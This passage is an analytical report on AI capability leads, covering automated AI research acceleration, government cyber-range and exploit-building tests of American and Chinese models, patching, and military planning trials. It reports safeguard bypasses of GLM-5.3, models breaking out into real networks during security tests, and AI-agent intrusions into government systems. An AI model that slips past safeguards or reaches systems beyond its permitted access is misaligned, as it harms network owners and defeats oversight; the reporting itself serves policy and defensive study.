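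OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes.

These figures can be used to estimate how wide the threshold is. The odds of success on the shorter tasks rose by a factor of 2.9 in seven months. Going from 10% to 90% success means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take about 29 months at that pace. The same calculation for the longer tasks gives about 24 months. Both widths are at least three times the lag of Chinese models, so this threshold is graded. A rival seven months behind OpenAI would be roughly where OpenAI was in March, with half the success rate or a little less.

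OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the work they give to agents, so the figures do not isolate the effect of better models. If researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, which seems likely, the figures understate how fast the models are improving, and the threshold is narrower than estimated. But it would have to be less than a third of the estimated width to be sharp for rivals seven months apart.

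Success also varied widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run finished models. AI therefore seems to be taking over research one kind of work at a time, which makes the change more gradual for a whole laboratory. It also means the slowest kind of work will limit the overall speed of research for some time.

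Work that needs judgement seems to be among the slow kinds. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. When outside researchers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, they found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for its predecessor, but judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic attributes the model's failure to find the fifth insight to these weaknesses and a shortage of time.

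Claude did much better in an experiment Anthropic published in April, in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week, and the agents closed 97% of it. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

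The agents probably did well because they could quickly check each idea against a score. The outside researchers' problem was also well defined and gave fast, clear feedback, unlike much AI research, so the model's four insights out of five may overstate how well it would do on AI research in general. The human share may stop shrinking well above 1% if a large part of AI research cannot be scored like this, but it could fall quickly if laboratories can turn most of that research into scored problems.

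*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the automation of research from the acceleration it might cause. It finds good evidence that AI is doing more and more of the work, citing a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation by 2028. But it finds little evidence about how much this would speed up progress. The report argues that full automation might only keep the present trend going, because computing power is limited and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

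AI companies have kept up their pace partly by hiring more researchers and buying more chips each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. If automated researchers only replaced that growth in staff, a country could automate all of its AI research without seeing a jump in progress. A follower that failed to automate would still fall behind, because its own progress would slow.

### A line at twice the pace

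Anthropic applies the idea of a critical point to its own models by setting a threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI makes progress dramatically faster, for example two years of progress in one year. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

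In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The model had already beaten the best human results on every task in a set that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research ability, so the tasks could no longer serve that purpose. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. Only one of 18 people it surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself proved overstated when checked, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

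Anthropic's overall measure of capability had nevertheless begun rising 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company placed the bend in the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the change to human discoveries. It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from older models, so the measure would show Mythos Preview's own effect only in its successors.

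METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

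If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory gets that speed-up when AI does 44% of the work instantly and the other 56%, including waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Anthropic would then be far from the part of the curve where automating the last few per cent of the work matters. But 1.8 is well above the 1.3 that Anthropic's figures implied in April. By the rule derived from those figures, a speed-up of 1.8 would require researchers to be 23 times as productive as they are without AI. Either METR's estimate is too high or computing power limits progress less than Anthropic thought.

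There are reasons to doubt the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. When METR included models from all developers in its main calculation, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold shows how little changes at the moment of crossing. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the figure just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*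 (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A laboratory working at 1.97 times its old pace is in practically the same position as one working at 2.03 times. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, that an earlier Anthropic report overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

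Longer trends also look more like a slope than a critical point. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed the speed-up that came with reasoning models, and a pair of straight lines predicted those three best. The lines did better than a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, as the feedback model does when r is above 1. This suggests a single change of pace, but it is weak evidence about r because people did most of the research in those years.

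So far, the evidence points to a slope that is getting steeper. If Anthropic doubled its pace and a rival seven months behind did the same seven months later, the rival would end up trailing by 14 months of progress at the old pace. That would be a heavy disadvantage, but it would not shut the rival out. A rival that never sped up would fall behind by a further month every month. A critical point further up the slope remains possible, and the leader might not notice passing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In the simplified model, six months of feedback at an r of 1.1 instead of 0.9 makes software only about 25% better, while METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, made with access to the company's own data, is uncertain by more than a factor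 of two.

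## Cyber offence: what a lag of months costs

Cyber offence is easier to measure than AI research, because an attempt to break into a system usually either works or fails. British and American government testers have also run Chinese and American models on the same simulated attacks. Their results show what a follower a few months behind cannot yet do, and events since April 2026 show what the leader gained from being ahead.

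### The two tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to get through 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no security staff or defensive software, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the end. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

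ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a narrower skill against better-protected software. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way of using it. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and asks it to build an exploit for each. The model earns partial credit for milestones, from crashing V8 to *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any program the attacker chooses on the target. Because the flaws are already known, the test doesn't measure how well a model finds new ones.

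### Did capability jump in April 2026?

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. On the later trend, a follower four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a follower seven months behind can handle tasks a little over a third as long.

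Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not measure the margin because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also left open whether the two models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of an even faster trend.

Two outside analyses estimated the jump in months and got very different answers. *How good is Mythos?*, from the newsletter Point Estimate, pooled the public cyber results in May and found Mythos Preview about 0.75 months ahead of trend, with 2.6 months at the optimistic end. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it about 7 months ahead in building exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For GPT-5.5, Point Estimate found 1.4 months and Epoch AI found 3.

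Mythos Preview had two versions, which explains part of the difference. Some early results, including AISI's 3 out of 10, came from an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A newer version tested by AISI finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control network and which no model had completed before. Point Estimate used the earlier results.

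The choice of tests explains much of the rest. Point Estimate's strongest evidence against a jump was CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 old vulnerabilities, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that flaws in CyberGym stop any model from scoring much higher, which would hide a gap between the two. Much of the jump Epoch AI measured came from ExploitBench and another new test, both of which left the best models plenty of room to improve.

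Epoch AI's estimate is therefore the better guide to exploit building, though its interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. If the middle figure is right, the leader made seven months of normal progress in one release, which is about the whole lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI was less sure about finding vulnerabilities, for which it had no unsaturated test.

Even a jump of seven months does not necessarily mean that Mythos Preview had a skill its predecessor lacked. Point Estimate notes that Opus 4.6 reached step 28 of 32 in its best run. Because every step of this long task has to succeed, a model that sometimes gets that far needs to become only somewhat more reliable to start finishing. On The Last Ones, at least, the change in April looks more like an outcome threshold than an ability threshold.

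The crossing was still quick. The best result rose from zero completed runs out of ten to six in about two months, but progress then slowed, and the best model in late July completed seven. Crossing this threshold must therefore take more than three months, but ten runs per model are too few to show how much longer.

### One follower on four measures

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its release and compared it with the most cyber-capable American models, whose safeguards they had switched off. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. The rest of the table comes from the joint AISI/CAISI assessment.

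| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, with partial credit | 32% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 1.7 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 | 6 to 7 |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 in 41 | 20 in 41 | probably above 7 |

The deficit looks like a matter of degree on the first two measures. Kimi K3 got a little under half the score and three-fifths of the steps. Its average of 17 steps is just above that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older.

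The gap is wider on completed runs, though the samples are small. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 39%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker using Kimi K3 would need ten runs on average for each success, while one using the best American model would need fewer than two. If nobody is watching the network, the extra runs mainly add to the attacker's costs.

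The American models achieved full code execution for about half of the vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 for none, the closest any result comes to a complete shut-out. But Kimi K3 may still be able to do it, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who kept trying enough targets would still get into at least one.

The zero is also lower than Kimi K3's other results would suggest. On CAISI's odds scale, scores of 32% and 76% are about 330 points apart. If the same deficit applied to full code execution, Kimi K3 should have achieved it in about five of the 41 cases. This estimate is rough because an ExploitBench score counts milestones as well as finished exploits, but it suggests that something besides the general lag limited the model's performance.

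One possible explanation for Kimi K3's shortfall is that a finished exploit requires every earlier milestone, so small weaknesses multiply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the result with another, Moonshot's alleged distillation of American models. If the safeguards on those models block most requests for exploits, a company that copies their answers would get few examples of how to write one. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the shortfall came from a gap in Kimi K3's training, which a Chinese company could fill by training a model on such tasks itself.

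### How long the gap in exploits lasted

A Chinese company seems to have done so within a month. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The two models share a base model, so the gain came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

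On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 was level with the American leaders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its score as 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If CyberGym is saturated, the similar scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable. On ExploitBench, which is not saturated, Mythos 5 scored 78%, well ahead of GLM-5.3. Z.ai itself said that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming vulnerabilities than at deep exploitation or complete operations.

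Anthropic's researchers nevertheless concluded that the qualitative gap had closed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. They also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic, too, has a commercial interest here, but Epoch AI later got GLM-5.3 to produce complete exploits as well.

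GLM-5.3 remained further behind the leading models on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Mythos Preview came out on 7 April and GLM-5.3 a little over four months later. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff apparently first had Mythos Preview, the lead in building complete exploits lasted less than six months. Both periods are much shorter than the 11 months scaling01 projected Chinese models would need to equal Mythos Preview in general capability. GLM-5.3 did not fully match Mythos Preview, but an attacker who needs a working exploit doesn't need a model that is equally good at everything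 else.

Broader measures give similar lags. In July, UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that its comparison covered only models from February or earlier, so it did not show how quickly open models would match April's advance. It also treated the longer figure, from cyber ranges, as weaker evidence, because when a model stalls halfway through a range, testers can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

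In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag is longer than the one implied by the arrival of working exploits, probably because the index averages many tests and GLM-5.3 is stronger in some than in others. The next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may already have shortened the lag. Moonshot planned to release its weights in early November and reported results suggesting it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

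### A harder range

By the end of the year, the leading models could break into harder networks. AISI had built tougher ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

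In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be high.

This is the best evidence so far of a sharp threshold in cyber offence. In August, Z.ai chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the OpenAI model for comparison. If that was OpenAI's best model at the time, OpenAI's models went from no successes to near-certain success in less than four months. Most estimates put Chinese models further behind than that, so there may now be a period when American models, but not Chinese ones, can reliably break into a network of this kind. AISI has not yet published a result for a Chinese model on Zero Energy, but GLM-5.3's result of three scenarios out of 13 suggests that it would struggle.

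The result has some weaknesses as evidence of a threshold. Thesis9 notes that an error in the setup gave the model a head start, and that no security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, and a defended version of Zero Energy could separate the models differently. The NCSC still took the result seriously enough to publish a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day.

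*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out into real networks they were not supposed to touch. Most did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that models can break into real systems, but many real systems are easier targets than Zero Energy.

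### What defenders did with the lead

Anthropic used its lead for defence. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, with up to $100 million in credits to run it. Fasano and colleagues say these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

The effect shows up in public records. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase continued. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming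 months, warns cyber chief*).

It is harder to say how much of this required the best model. Glasswing provided a lot of money as well as Mythos Preview, and spending the same money on older models might have uncovered many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, but AISLE's claim suggests that the ability was not exclusive to the leader.

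The clearest check comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One program is a small sample, and curl's code is unusually clean. Still, if Mythos Preview could detect a whole class of flaws that earlier models missed, curl would have been a good place to find them.

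Glasswing's partners were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite security researcher, although the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in less than three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This saves reviewers time when there are thousands of reports to check.

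Defenders therefore got a head start of four to five months and used it to fix far more flaws than usual. A follower with an older model and a similar budget could probably have found many of the same flaws, so the head start seems to have come more from a decision to spend money on defence than from the follower's models being weaker.

### Attacks with weaker models

Meanwhile, attackers were operating without the best models. Over four days in early July, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, called it the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. The attackers built the system from two freely available agent frameworks, and Dream could not tell which model they used. Taiwan's digital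 ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2026) refers to suspected Chinese actors in what appears to be the same case.

Lee also describes a case with more direct evidence of state use. TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks hackers, found that groups affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. Those models were months behind the American frontier and even further behind Mythos Preview in cyber skill.

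Britain has seen something similar among attackers in general. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. As recently as early November, British officials had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities.

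An attacker may be able to rent the leader's model, perhaps through a reseller, or trick the provider into allowing its use, in which case the follower's own lag hardly matters. The provider can spot such an attacker and cut it off, but nobody can do that when the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe therefore considers a weaker model that attackers can run in private the more urgent problem.

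Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it against about 70 networks for the cost of attacking one with Opus.

### Whether anyone was shut out

Nobody was shut out of attacking weakly defended networks. Kimi K3 could sometimes take over such a network in July, and the Taiwanese case shows that attackers were already doing real damage with the tools they had. Nor was the ability confined to one American company, since by then four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones.

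As far as public tests show, no Chinese model could reliably build complete exploits against a well-protected browser between April and August. A similar gap may have opened this autumn for attacks on networks like Zero Energy.

But these are gaps between models, and states don't depend on models alone. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi describe a Chinese hacking apparatus that rivals America's in sophistication and scale, and that already keeps dormant access to American water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems. People built nearly all of it. One contractor group that worked for China's security ministry and army ran its own scanning platform from 2018 until June 2026, and its targets included NASA and the US Senate. A country with such people can break into a hardened network without a frontier model, only more slowly and at greater cost. Between April and August,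 China could still do this work by hand but lacked a cheap way to automate it.

The length of the gap would have mattered more if the United States had used it to attack. There is no public evidence that it did, but such an operation would be secret, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that nothing happened. Ferren and colleagues, who say the United States leads in AI "only by months", report that past American operations disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. They also want the US government to use AI to harden American software before adversaries can exploit it, which is roughly what Glasswing set out to do.

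### How patching changes the value of a lead

A lead in finding vulnerabilities has different value for attackers and defenders because of patching, which means fixing flaws and sending the fixes to users. If a defender fixes a flaw in May, the fix still protects against it in September, when the follower's model becomes good enough to find it, so the defender's gain lasts longer than the lead.

The fixes help only to the extent that the two sides' models find the same flaws. If the follower's model in September would find only what the leader's found in April, patching has removed nearly everything it could have used. In curl, one model had little left to find after others had searched, which suggests a good deal of overlap, at least in software that many people have examined.

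Patching has a further advantage when an attack needs several flaws in a row, as attacks on browsers often do. Suppose an attack needs three, and defenders have fixed half of the flaws that the attacker's model would otherwise have found. If the attacker had one candidate flaw for each stage, the chance of still having a working flaw at every stage is one in eight. With three candidates for each stage, it is about two in three. A head start therefore protects well only if defenders use it to fix most of the flaws that can be found.

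An attacker's lead shrinks over time, because a secret exploit is useful only until somebody else finds and fixes the flaw, and using the exploit may reveal it. The attacker has to act during the lead, though access gained in that time can outlast the fix, as China's dormant access to American infrastructure might. The leader also can't use its lead fully for both attack and defence, because China and the United States run much of the same software. American agencies can no longer use the flaws in Linux and Firefox that Glasswing's partners fixed against China.

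Fixes can also help a follower directly. Open-source projects publish code changes days before the update reaches users, and in that time anyone can study the changes to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation. Each success then cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The exploits let an attacker read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page.

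In this experiment, a model months behind the frontier did not need to find the original flaw itself, because the defenders had already found it. The leader's defensive work thus gave the follower a list of places to look while users waited for the update. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second flaw that was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. A similar effort against Chrome, using about $100,000 of computing, failed.

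Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Many organisations install updates much more slowly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Glasswing's head start was very useful to a browser maker that could deliver a fix within weeks, but it didn't help a water company that takes six months to install updates, because by the time the company installed the fixes from April, anyone with GLM-5.3 could have been studying them for weeks.

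## Military planning and autonomous weapons

A model can attack a network by itself, but winning a war also depends on troops, fuel and finding an enemy who hides. People who expect a lead in AI to carry over to the battlefield make three claims, each with different evidence. The first is that a better planner could set traps its opponent cannot see, which so far rests on theory. The second is that forces commanded at machine speed would make slower ones irrelevant, which trials and combat have begun to test. The third and most ambitious is that AI could let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

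### Traps beyond the planning horizon

Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably judge consequences. Some moves look good up to a certain depth but turn out badly beyond it. A side that can see past that depth can lure an opponent with a shorter horizon into making such a move.

Suppose an army supplies a brigade along an old road that carries 500 tonnes a week. A shorter road over a bridge would carry 600, but the army could staff it only by closing its depots on the old road. Its opponent has rockets that could destroy the bridge but needs three weeks to move them into range.

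| Week | Event | Gain or loss compared with the old road (tonnes) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Army closes the old depots and uses the bridge | +100 | +100 |
| 2 | Supplies cross the bridge | +100 | +200 |
| 3 | Supplies cross while the rockets move into range | +100 | +300 |
| 4 | Opponent destroys the bridge | −500 | −200 |

A planner that looks three weeks ahead predicts a gain of 300 tonnes and switches roads, while one that looks four weeks ahead predicts a loss of 200 tonnes and stays on the old road. An opponent that knows the army plans only three weeks ahead can leave the bridge standing as bait. If the army ignores the bridge, the opponent has wasted only the effort of moving some rockets.

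Looking one week further ahead reverses the decision, even if the planning horizon grew gradually. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect sudden jumps in military options when planners can look far enough ahead to detect typical traps. They do not measure how far ahead real traps lie or how far ahead current models can plan.

It is also unclear how much a lead in AI lengthens a planner's horizon. If a planner has to consider ten plausible continuations at each step, looking one step further takes ten times the computing power. America's roughly fivefold advantage in computing power would then extend its horizon by about 0.7 of a step. If a better model could narrow the choice to three continuations, the same advantage would add almost one and a half steps. Two rivals with similar AI might therefore differ by a step or less, which matters only for traps within the leader's horizon but beyond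 the follower's. If traps were spread evenly over depths from two to ten steps, a one-step lead would expose the follower to one in nine of them.

The example also assumes that the army plans only once. At the start of week 2, the three-week planner can foresee the week 4 attack and still has two weeks to reopen its old depots. If reopening takes two weeks, the army escapes with its extra supplies, but if it takes a month, the army is caught. A planner that looks one step less far ahead sees the danger one step later, so the trap works only if the army can't reverse its decision in the time left.

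Real planners also don't look equally far ahead on every problem. Suppose one side looks one to five weeks ahead and its opponent two to six, with each whole number of weeks equally likely. The first side spots a four-week trap 40% of the time and its opponent spots one 60% of the time. The one-week deficit in average horizon still makes a side more likely to miss the trap, but no longer guarantees that it will.

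Hedging helps even a planner that doesn't detect the trap. If the army keeps the old depots staffed, which takes 60 tonnes a week, it gains 40 tonnes in each of the first three weeks and falls back on the old road in the fourth. It ends 120 tonnes ahead, which is better than refusing the bridge. A planner that looks only three weeks ahead and relies on its own forecast would reject this hedge, because it expects to gain 300 tonnes without it. An army that keeps reserves out of habit would have this protection anyway.

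Human review works similarly, since an officer may know that bridges get bombed but not work out when. If reviewers caught half of the traps a model missed, they would halve the disadvantage of its shorter planning horizon. Reviewers who trust the machine too much will catch fewer, though Horowitz (2026) thinks this automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI.

In war, the assumption that fails most often is that planners have good information. If a planner predicts each step correctly 80% of the time, it gets three steps in a row right 51% of the time and four steps 41% of the time. It can't find out where the rockets are just by using more computing power. The side setting the trap also has to predict correctly that the army will take the bridge and close its depots.

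A deficit of months in general models could plausibly carry over to military planning, because planning is largely desk work. American forces reportedly used Claude, a general model, in starting operations in Iran. For most of a campaign, the side with the weaker model would probably fall into somewhat more traps and recover from many of them. The deficit would matter most in a deception before a surprise attack, because the victim would have already committed its forces and would have no chance to plan again.

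### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planners in a series of trials called DASH. In DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, both planned strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. According to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which made the AI tools about 400 times faster per plan. But some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the general who announced the results told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

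DASH 3, held that September, also measured the quality of plans. Six companies and an Air Force team brought AI tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable.

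That result is weaker evidence of the model's quality than it seems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, but the company behind the winning tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human planners were deliberately put under stress and given problems outside their training, and one of them had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The published score is for the best tool only, so readers can't tell how much the choice of model mattered.

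The trial also covered only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan. If AI did all 13 and got each right 97% of the time, the whole plan would be sound 67% of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Later trials have focused on fitting the tools to their users. In the one that ended in September 2026, developers worked on the same floor as the operators and changed the software while the operators used it (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

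Speed alone gives the leader in AI little advantage over a follower that also has AI. In DASH 2, the AI tools took eight seconds and the human staff took 16 minutes. A follower with tools half as fast would take 16 seconds, which is hardly different by comparison. Even the gap between machines and people may not matter much if planning is a small part of the operation. If arming, fuelling and flying take three hours, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the operation by 9%. A ship with one minute to respond to incoming missiles would gain far more from the faster tools.

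Dogfights are another case where reaction time matters. In 2020, an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulation gave the AI its opponent's exact position, and the AI was a specialised system that had learned by trial and error, rather than a general model. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond visual range. At that distance, a pilot has to find an opponent who may be jamming its radar, so good data matter more and fast reactions less.

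### What made the difference in combat

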